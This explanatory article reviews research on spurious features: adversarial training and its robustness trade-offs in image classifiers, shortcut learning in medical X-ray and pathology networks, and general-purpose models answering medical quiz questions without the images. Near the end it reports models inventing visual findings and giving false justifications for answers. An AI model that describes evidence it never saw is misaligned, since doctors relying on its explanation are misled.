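| Training | Unaltered digits | Usual robustness score | Agreement with people on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
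| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gave the best compromise, but ordinary robustness still fell by 10 points while agreement rose by 13. The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues trained the ordinary network further on altered digits with automatically assigned labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

### Beyond handwritten digits

MNIST is a very simple dataset, and Jacobsen and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that it is usually a poor choice for studying attacks. They defend using it because it was the only image task on which classifiers had become robust to large changes, and many researchers considered it nearly solved. If robustness within a norm works anywhere, it should work there. Tramèr and colleagues add that other tasks will show the same trade-off once networks become robust enough. This is a fair reason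 to test the principle on MNIST, but the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other tasks, because MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels made the bright-pixel feature so robust.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 photographs, many attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255 change the true class, and some at 16/255 partly change it. In one example, a frog begins to look like a deer, but standard adversarial training would still label it "frog". Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced a standard method's accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. The paper's method lets the network's answer move partway towards the new class on strongly altered images, and it outperformed earlier defences at both budgets.

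The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which Addepalli and colleagues considered imperceptible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found exceptions. Their best network had 73.7% accuracy under attack and misclassified 2,629 images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can classify images, labelled these images. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer fitted the original label. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else.

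The benchmark counts each of these agreements as the network's error, just as the usual score in the toy task penalises the classifier that uses $x_1$. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90% on the benchmark, so a network that reached 100% would have to disagree with people on many images. The 90% is a rough estimate because it's based on three raters from the research team. They also didn't check the images on which the network kept its original answer, so the study doesn't measure how often current networks miss a real change.

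*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a larger human test with ImageNet photographs and nine animal categories. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second. When images were changed using an adversarially trained network, with an ℓ2 budget of 30, people's answers differed from the original category about 90% of the time. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. A classifier robust at 30 would therefore have to ignore changes that most people see. The experiment doesn't show that existing ImageNet classifiers are too robust, because the most effective network was trained with a budget of only 3.

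*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) reaches the same conclusion using line drawings. Adding a faint outline of a parachute to a photograph of something else is a small change by the usual norms, but people recognise the parachute, so a classifier that matches human vision should respond to it too.

In other respects, hardening can make networks more like people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares large image changes that barely alter a network's response. People recognised the resulting images more easily when they came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which it was hard to find two images of different classes that gave a hardened network nearly identical class scores, although this is easy with ordinary networks. They see no contradiction with their own result, which concerns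 the network's final answer when image changes stay within a fixed size limit. A hardened network's scores may shift when a 3 becomes a 5, but not by enough to change its answer.

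## ImageNet classifiers trained against attack that rely more on the background

The certified digit classifier ignored changes to the digit. Training against attack can have a related side effect on networks that classify photographs, making them rely less on the object and more on its surroundings. Moayeri and colleagues derived this effect in a simple linear model, then looked for it in twenty ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained against attack.

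They describe it as a trade-off between robustness to attack and robustness to distribution shift, meaning accuracy on data that differ from the training data, such as photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar places. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues concerned a different trade-off, between robustness to attack and accuracy on ordinary inputs from the same source as the training data.

### The linear model

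The model predicts a number instead of a class. The input $X$ is a list of Gaussian features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the target is

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}} \rangle + W.$$

The brackets mean that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the products are summed. $W$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Each feature is either core or spurious, and the true weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero on the spurious ones. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information once the core features are known. Without an attacker and with unlimited data, the best weights are $\theta^{\text{opt}}$, so any weight that adversarial training puts on a spurious feature is a response to the attack.

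For weights θ and a budget ε in the norm $\ell_p$, the adversarial loss is the average squared error after the worst permitted change:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \left(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\right)^2\Big].$$

Moayeri and colleagues prove that this equals

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2.$$

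Here $\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^T\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$ is the ordinary squared error without an attack. The constants are $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.363$. $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the dual norm of the weights, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Against an ℓ2 attack it is the ordinary length of the weight vector, against an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of the absolute weights, and against an ℓ1 attack (which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all features) it is the largest absolute weight.

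The derivation takes three steps:

1. A change δ moves the prediction by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$. Hölder's inequality limits this to $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, and the attacker can always reach the limit in either direction. If $e$ is the error before the attack, the worst squared error is therefore $(|e| + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q)^2$.
2. Expanding the square and averaging gives $\mathbb{E}[e^2] + 2\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\,\mathbb{E}|e| + \varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2$.
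3. The error $e$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, so $\mathbb{E}[e^2] = \sigma_\theta^2$ and $\mathbb{E}|e| = c_1\sigma_\theta$. Substituting these and regrouping the terms gives the formula.

The ordinary error $\sigma_\theta$ is smallest at the true weights, but the term $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, which measures how far the attacker can move the prediction, may be smaller at other weights. The loss is also convex, so a search for the best weights cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

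### Why the attacker's norm matters

Suppose there are two features, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Only the first is core, with a true weight of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the budget is 0.5. The formula then gives these losses:

| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true weights | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
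| (0.93, 0), the best core-only weights | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.026 | 0.289 | 0.302 | 0.405 |

The best core-only weight is slightly below 1 because a smaller weight gives the attacker less influence. Under an ℓ2 attack, moving some weight to the spurious feature reduces the loss further, because the attacker has to divide its budget among the features that the model uses. Against the true weights, the attacker shifts the core feature by the full 0.5, which moves the prediction by 0.5. Against (0.8, 0.2), its best attack shifts the core feature by 0.485 and the spurious one by 0.121, which moves the prediction by only 0.412. This smaller movement lowers the loss by more than the added ordinary error raises it. The added error is small because the spurious feature is a good substitute for the core one. The best weights overall are about (0.80, 0.14), with a loss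 of 0.292.

An ℓ∞ attacker can shift both features by the full 0.5, which moves the prediction by 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Splitting the weight therefore gives no protection and only adds error, so the core-only weights remain the best choice under an ℓ∞ attack in this example.

That can change if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values were five times as large, a weight of 0.04 would have the same effect on ordinary predictions as 0.2 had before. The weights would sum to 0.84 instead of 1, and the ℓ∞ loss would fall from 0.405 to about 0.310, below the core-only loss of 0.322. A shift of 0.5 is large relative to the core feature but small relative to the enlarged spurious one, so the spurious feature becomes more robust than the core feature.

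Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a model with two core and three spurious features. They measured the spurious share of the squared weights. For the weights (0.8, 0.2), this share is 0.04/0.68, or about 6%. It grew with the budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks it grew only after they scaled up the spurious features. Under ℓ1 attacks it levelled off at the fraction of features that were spurious, which would be three fifths here. An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest weight, so a large budget pushes the model towards equal weights on all features.

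They then simulated a distribution shift by adding random noise to the coefficients that tie the spurious features to the rest. They compared two models trained against attack, one that used all the features and one that had only the core features. Either model could have the lower loss before the shift, but the one that used all the features consistently did worse after it.

The linear model assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for an object and its background, but not for an object's colour, which may be spurious even though it is in the same pixels as the shape. The formula also assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out errors from having too few examples. Ordinary training already gives the spurious features zero weight in this model, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them or leave it at zero.

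### Twenty networks and two kinds of shift

The study of real networks used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with five budgets per norm. Two ordinary networks served as baselines. Training against attack reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, as these figures for ResNet-50 show:

| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
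| None | 75.8% | None | 75.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.1% | 0.5/255 | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 1/255 | 72.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 2/255 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 4/255 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 8/255 | 54.5% |

Moayeri and colleagues first compared the networks' accuracy on two test sets that differ from ImageNet. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, which affects object and background alike and leaves their correlation intact. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of household objects, taken in people's homes with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Because a less accurate network will usually score lower on any test, they divided each network's accuracy on these sets by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was roughly the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for those trained against attack. They conclude that adversarial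 training harms robustness specifically where a change in the data breaks spurious correlations.

This comparison has two weaknesses. ObjectNet also changes the angle from which the object appears, so a network could do worse there because it recognises the object itself less well. The ratio may not fully correct for lower accuracy either. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and used a different correction. They fitted a trend line β to the ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the standard one, and defined effective robustness as the distance above that line:

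$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\right).$$

The line is straight only when both accuracies are converted to log-odds, so the ratio can differ between models even if a shift affects them equally. Suppose a shift divides every model's odds of a correct answer by six. A model with 75% accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which become 0.5 to 1, or 33%. A model with 55% accuracy falls to 17%. The ratio is 0.44 for the first model and 0.31 for the second. Part of the lower ObjectNet ratio could therefore come from lower accuracy before the shift.

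Using their own correction, Taori and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.26) between robustness to attack and effective robustness on ObjectNet. The direction matches Moayeri and colleagues' finding, but the relation is much weaker than the ratios suggest.

### Tests that change only the background

In another test, Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much accuracy fell. On RIVAL10, which merges 20 ImageNet classes into ten, networks trained with larger attack budgets became less sensitive to the object relative to the background, under both norms. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 classes, this happened only with ℓ2 training.

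They suggest that scale explains the difference. With ten very different classes, an attacker needs a large change to make one class's background resemble another's. With 1,000 classes, some other class always has a similar background, so a small change is enough. In the linear model's terms, the spurious features of the larger dataset have a smaller scale, so ℓ∞ training does not encourage a network to use them. This fits the theory, but they did not measure the scale of the backgrounds in either dataset.

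A more direct test uses ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes. Two versions of it show objects cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the first, the background comes from another picture of the same class, so a dog gets the background from a picture of a different dog. In the second, the background comes from a picture of a random class. The background gap is the accuracy on the first version minus the accuracy on the second. Both versions have the same cutting and pasting, so the gap isolates the effect of breaking the correlation between background and class.

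On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed, trained a new last layer, and compared accuracy on birds with matching and with mismatched backgrounds. The table gives the number of networks with a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary network of the same architecture.

| Test | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 background gap | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds gap | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

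The gaps also grew almost steadily with the training budget. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy when the backgrounds were random, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. The ℓ2 results held in other architectures. In a wider ResNet-50, for example, training with the largest ℓ2 budget made the background gap 50% larger than the baseline's.

Lower accuracy could again explain the larger gaps. According to *Corner Cases* (2025), the paper that introduced ImageNet-9 concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, so a network that loses 20 points of accuracy for any reason might show a larger gap. But in the accuracy table for ResNet-50, each ℓ2 network has an ℓ∞ counterpart with nearly the same accuracy, and the ℓ2 networks still have larger gaps more often. The linear model predicts this difference and accuracy can't explain it, so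 the contrast between the norms is better evidence for the theory than the comparison with ordinary networks.

The Waterbirds result also doesn't settle what the hardened networks had learned. Moayeri and colleagues fitted the new last layer to the biased training set, while Kirichenko and colleagues used balanced groups. The result shows that hardened features lead to more reliance on the background when the last layer is fitted to biased data. A last layer fitted to balanced groups might still be able to identify the bird from those features, as it did for ordinary networks.

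### A planted colour that improves the robustness score

If adversarial training favours some spurious features because they are hard to attack, then adding such a feature to the data should raise accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They made most of the pictures in five classes redder and most of those in the other five greener, by adding 0.25 to every pixel's value in the red or green channel. A small share of the pictures got the opposite colour, and they varied this share to control how well colour predicted the class. At the strongest setting they describe, the colour matched the class in 95% of the pictures. They trained ResNet-18 networks in the ordinary way and tested them on pictures with the same correlation.

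A more predictive colour raised ordinary accuracy, as one would expect, since it rules out half of the classes, but it raised accuracy under attack even more. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and the weakest correlation was up to four times as large under attack. Brightening and darkening the pictures instead of colouring them had a similar effect.

The likely reason is that the colour shift is too large for an attacker to undo. With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, an attacker could remove only about an eighth of a shift of 0.25. The tint is therefore a robust feature, but it is spurious because it has nothing to do with whether a picture shows a cat or a truck. The networks that relied on it had better robustness scores.

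Moayeri and colleagues found a similar result with natural backgrounds. They trained their ImageNet networks further on one of the two versions of ImageNet-9, then attacked them on test pictures from the same version. Networks did better on the version whose backgrounds matched the class, and this advantage was nearly always larger under attack.

Moayeri and colleagues present these experiments as evidence that earlier work tracing adversarial vulnerability to spurious features gave an incomplete account. The experiments don't contradict the relabelling results on CIFAR-10, because the faint patterns in those images were non-robust, whereas the tint is robust. A tester would have to swap the colours to find out whether a high score came from the tint.

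### When perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature

The linear model does not explain all the ℓ∞ results. In the wider ResNet-50, some ℓ∞ networks seemed to rely on the background less than the ordinary network. Moayeri and colleagues noted that, under their theory, ℓ∞ training can leave a spurious feature unused but cannot reduce existing reliance on one, and they left the question open.

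*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a setting in which such a reduction can happen. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The core feature is Gaussian, centred at $y\mu_1$. The spurious feature is centred at $y\mu_2$ with probability ζ and at $-y\mu_2$ otherwise, so ζ measures how biased the data are. Each feature's separability, $m = \mu^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, is larger when its two clusters are further apart relative to their spread.

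Unlike in the earlier setting, the core feature here is noisy, so the spurious feature adds information during training, as the lake did for the blurred sparrow. Even the best classifier for the unperturbed training data therefore gives the spurious feature some weight, and an attack can raise or lower that weight.

Standard adversarial training recomputes its perturbations after every update, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage process:

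1. Fit the best linear classifier to the unperturbed training data.
2. Move every training example by the full budget in the direction that most lowers this classifier's score for the correct label.
3. Fit a second linear classifier to the moved examples, with their original labels.
4. Compare the two classifiers on unperturbed test data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half of the time.

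They solve for both classifiers and compare their accuracy across a range of separabilities and biases. Under ℓ2 perturbations, they find no consistent improvement. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier is often more accurate than the first when the bias is moderate. When the bias is severe, it is more accurate only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one.

Three invented cases illustrate the conditions. Each feature has one dimension and a variance of 1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the classifier fitted to unperturbed data and the second is for the one fitted to perturbed data.

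| Case | Centres ($\mu_1$, $\mu_2$) | ζ | Spurious weight divided by core weight | Accuracy on balanced test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate bias | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.13 → 0.12 | 92.8% → 92.9% |
| Severe bias, core feature easier | 2, 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Severe bias, spurious feature easier | 1, 2 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 1.26 | 63.0% → 57.9% |

In the first case, the ℓ∞ perturbation moves both features by 0.1, so it weakens the spurious feature as much as the core one. An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight. With a comparable budget, it would move the core feature by 0.14 and the spurious one by only 0.02, which raises the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight from 0.13 to 0.14. Moayeri and colleagues make a similar argument about how the attacker divides its budget in their linear model.

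The gains in the first two cases are about a tenth of a percentage point, while the loss in the third is five points. These are only three cases, but they suggest that knowing ℓ∞ perturbations can help has limited practical use. The perturbations do harm when a spurious feature is both easy to learn and strongly correlated with the label, and such features are the most dangerous.

The two theories also focus on different properties of a feature, so neither replaces the other. Moayeri and colleagues consider its scale relative to the budget, while Wang and colleagues consider its separability. Multiplying all of a feature's values by five changes its scale but not its separability, because the distance between the clusters and their spread grow by the same factor.

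Wang and colleagues tested the two-stage process by running it and standard adversarial training on synthetic data with two features. The results matched the theory, except for scattered gains under ℓ2 that they attribute to noise. They did not test photographs, because no one has a good way to measure or control how separable the objects and backgrounds in them are. Their analysis may explain why ℓ∞ training gave mixed results on ImageNet, where backgrounds help predict the class but don't determine it. Testing this explanation would require measuring that separability in ImageNet.

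### Other costs and other shifts

ℓ∞ training has a weakness of its own. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, start from an earlier finding that networks trained this way depend heavily on a few important pixels, and fail when random noise or an obstruction affects those pixels. The linear formula suggests a reason. An ℓ∞ attack penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and statisticians use that same penalty when they want a model with few non-zero weights. An ℓ2 attack encourages a model to spread its weight. So the property that keeps an ℓ∞ model from adding spurious features may also make it depend on too few features. Chen and colleagues modified the training to even out the influence of the pixels. This cut the error rate under such noise by up to 60% and under obstructions by up to 16.5%,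 and the networks remained robust to attack.

Training against attack does not hurt under every distribution shift. Taori and colleagues tested models on neighbouring video frames that look almost identical to people. Models trained against attack had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one such dataset and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, because the difference between two frames resembles the small changes the models had trained on. But the hardened ResNet-50 models had started from a lower accuracy, so on the first dataset they were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one hardened model was 22.7 points above the trend line and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

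The form of the perturbation matters too. *Pyramid adversarial training* perturbs an image at several scales at once, from single pixels to large patches. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) describes a version that needs less computation, for vision transformers, a common type of image network. This version raised accuracy on ordinary images and on all five shifted datasets in the study. The drawback that Moayeri and colleagues found therefore depends on the perturbation and the shift, and a developer can't tell whether a network has it just from knowing that the network was trained on perturbed images.

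Among the models Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, but not reliably. For example, one network trained on 300 million images was slightly less robust than the trend line predicted. *Corner Cases* likewise cites a study in which reliance on spurious features depended more on a model's training data than on its training method.

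## Medical AI that reads the scanner, a correlated finding or no image at all

In medical data, the spurious feature can be a trace of the scanner, a second abnormality that tends to accompany the disease, or the wording of a question about an image, whereas on ImageNet it was usually scenery that is easy to see. A model that relies on such a feature can do well on new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data, so the weakness may not appear until another hospital uses the model.

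### Chest X-rays that reveal their hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai Hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in one collection than in the other two.

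| Source | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The researchers trained an image network on X-rays from Mount Sinai, NIH or both, and tested it on patients it had not seen. They used no X-rays from Indiana for training, so Indiana served as the outside hospital. They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

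| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network that scored 0.931 on the pooled data scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH ones. These scores are about the same as those of the networks trained at a single hospital, so using more data helped little within either hospital. The pooled score was higher because it also compares X-rays across hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH, so a network can correctly rank most pairs of one pneumonia X-ray and one without pneumonia just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule using only each hospital's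 pneumonia rate would score 0.861.

Pooling the data didn't make the network worse in Indiana, where its 0.815 was the highest of the three scores. It made the test at home misleading. At a threshold that catches 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 70.6% of the other X-rays in the pooled test set. In Indiana, a threshold set in the same way let it clear only 23.0%. (Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUC could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.745 and 0.885.)

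Zech and colleagues tested whether an X-ray reveals its origin by training another network to identify the hospital. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. They then divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each and measured how strongly each region pointed to NIH. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in image processing or compression could leave such traces. The hospital's signature is spurious because it isn't a sign of disease, but it is robust in the sense that it stays readable elsewhere when one part of the image is damaged.

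Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid this. A network correctly sorted all 6,254 test X-rays from Mount Sinai by whether they came from inpatients or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues learned afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's files had inverted colours. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

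A network's ability to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so. The best evidence that it did comes from five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
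| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on images from the training hospitals and from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the score at the training hospitals rose, but all four networks trained on unbalanced data scored lower in Indiana than the one trained on balanced data. A developer who picked the network with the best score at the training hospitals would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are again imprecise, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets.

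This experiment also addresses a weakness of the first one. At Mount Sinai, a program labelled an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, and most of the X-rays came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Some of the accuracy lost between hospitals could therefore be due to different labels or sicker patients. Across the five training sets, the hospitals and their labelling rules stayed the same and only the pneumonia rates changed.

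Testing at an outside hospital does not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A network that detects the tube could do well at any hospital that treats the condition this way. It might then miss emergency department patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube yet, and these patients most need the diagnosis. A tester would need X-rays of untreated patients to catch this error.

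In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 paper by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee as an example of Covid-19 detection systems relying on digital watermarks in X-rays. They note that researchers found both the watermarks and the chest tubes by manual inspection.

### A mutation inferred from another condition

A correlation can also fail within one hospital, if it holds for patients overall but not for some group of them. Cancer pathology has many such correlations. Some treatments depend on a tumour's biomarkers, such as a mutation in a certain gene, which laboratories normally identify with molecular tests. Developers have trained networks to predict these biomarkers from ordinary microscope images of the tissue, which would be faster and cheaper.

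Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and their colleagues examined such networks in a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They analysed samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Their main example is a mutation in the gene BRAF. This mutation often occurs with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which faulty DNA repair lets errors build up in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. A network trained to detect the BRAF mutation may learn to recognise the two together, or mainly MSI.

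An example with invented numbers shows how well this can work. Suppose 1,000 tumours divide as follows:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| With MSI | 100 | 100 |
| Without MSI | 40 | 760 |

A network that detects MSI perfectly, and has no other information about BRAF, would reach an AUC of 0.80 for the mutation. But all 200 tumours with MSI would get the same score, so the score would not separate the 100 with the mutation from the 100 without it. The AUC would be 0.5 in that group and also among the tumours without MSI.

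Dawood and colleagues looked for this pattern by measuring accuracy within subgroups, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers, and found that it fell substantially. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* reports that performance often depended on related biomarkers, the tumour's grade or its overall number of mutations. If a network responded only to the mutation's own effect on the tissue, and that effect looked the same in every subgroup, its AUC would stay about the same. A fall is therefore good evidence that the network relies on something else, though it could also mean that the mutation's effect is harder to see in some tumours. The networks may still have learned something about their targets.

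Pathologists already grade each tumour by how abnormal the tissue looks. For some biomarkers, this grade alone predicted the result with around 75% accuracy, and the networks reached just over 80%. Someone who compared the networks with guessing would greatly overestimate what they add in a clinic that already has the grades.

Minhas still sees uses for these tools in research and in deciding which patients to test first, but not as replacements for molecular tests. If they replaced those tests, a patient with only one of the two biomarkers could get a treatment aimed at the other. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often this would happen, because patients who have only one of the two may be a small part of the test set, like the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset.

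Pathology networks also face the problem that Zech and colleagues found with X-rays. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists differences between laboratories in staining, scanner optics, image compression and tissue thickness, and it describes mutation classifiers that did worse on patients from another source. It also notes that when a prediction disagrees with a laboratory test, the network isn't always wrong. Laboratories can test for MSI in several ways, and the results sometimes conflict, so a prediction that contradicts one test may agree with another.

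### Medical questions answered without the image

Unlike the single-task networks discussed so far, general-purpose models such as GPT-5 can take an image together with a written question, and developers often report their scores on medical quizzes. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested leading models of that year on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). Each question combines a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash.

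They first removed the images and left the text unchanged. They then repeated this with 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer from the text alone. These often ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and have five options, so guessing gives 20%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | *JAMA*, with image | *JAMA*, without | *NEJM*, with image | *NEJM*, without | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, without |
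|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

GPT-5 lost less than four points on the *JAMA* questions without the images. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues found that most *JAMA* cases can be solved from the text, so a model could score high on them even if it couldn't read images at all.

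The 175 selected questions are more informative. GPT-5 got 66 of them right without the image, while guessing would give about 35, so the text and the options must contain some useful information. It got 50 more right with the image, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 ignores images. Removing an input, such as the image here or a robot's instruction in a blank-instruction test, measures how much of its score a model can get without that input. A different test is needed to find out how the model uses the input when it is present.

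The best response to a missing image is often to point out that it's missing. GPT-4o frequently refused to choose an option, which gave it the lowest accuracy in the table (3.4%), but Gu and colleagues suggest that refusing may be the more appropriate behaviour. However, the researchers had told the models to reply only with the number and text of an option, so the other models were following instructions when they guessed. The experiment doesn't show how often they would guess in a normal conversation with a doctor.

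The models' explanations are more worrying. When Gu and colleagues asked models to justify answers given without an image, some described visual findings anyway. The researchers also reviewed the models' reasoning by hand and found correct answers with false justifications, and early misreadings of the image that led to confident wrong conclusions. A doctor who checks whether the explanation mentions the right signs could therefore mistake a guess for a reading of the image.

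### How the guesses work

Gu and colleagues give three possible reasons for the extra correct answers: some diagnoses are more common than others, some words tend to appear together, and the model may have memorised the question. Many of the questions are publicly available online, so their text and answers could have ended up in the training data by accident.

Two further tests on the same 175 questions changed the answer options, one of them by shuffling their order. Without images, shuffling lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of 10 questions, which the researchers interpret as reliance on the position of answers. With images, shuffling raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 70.9%, a difference of 8 questions. They attribute this rise at least partly to chance, which could also explain much of the fall without images.

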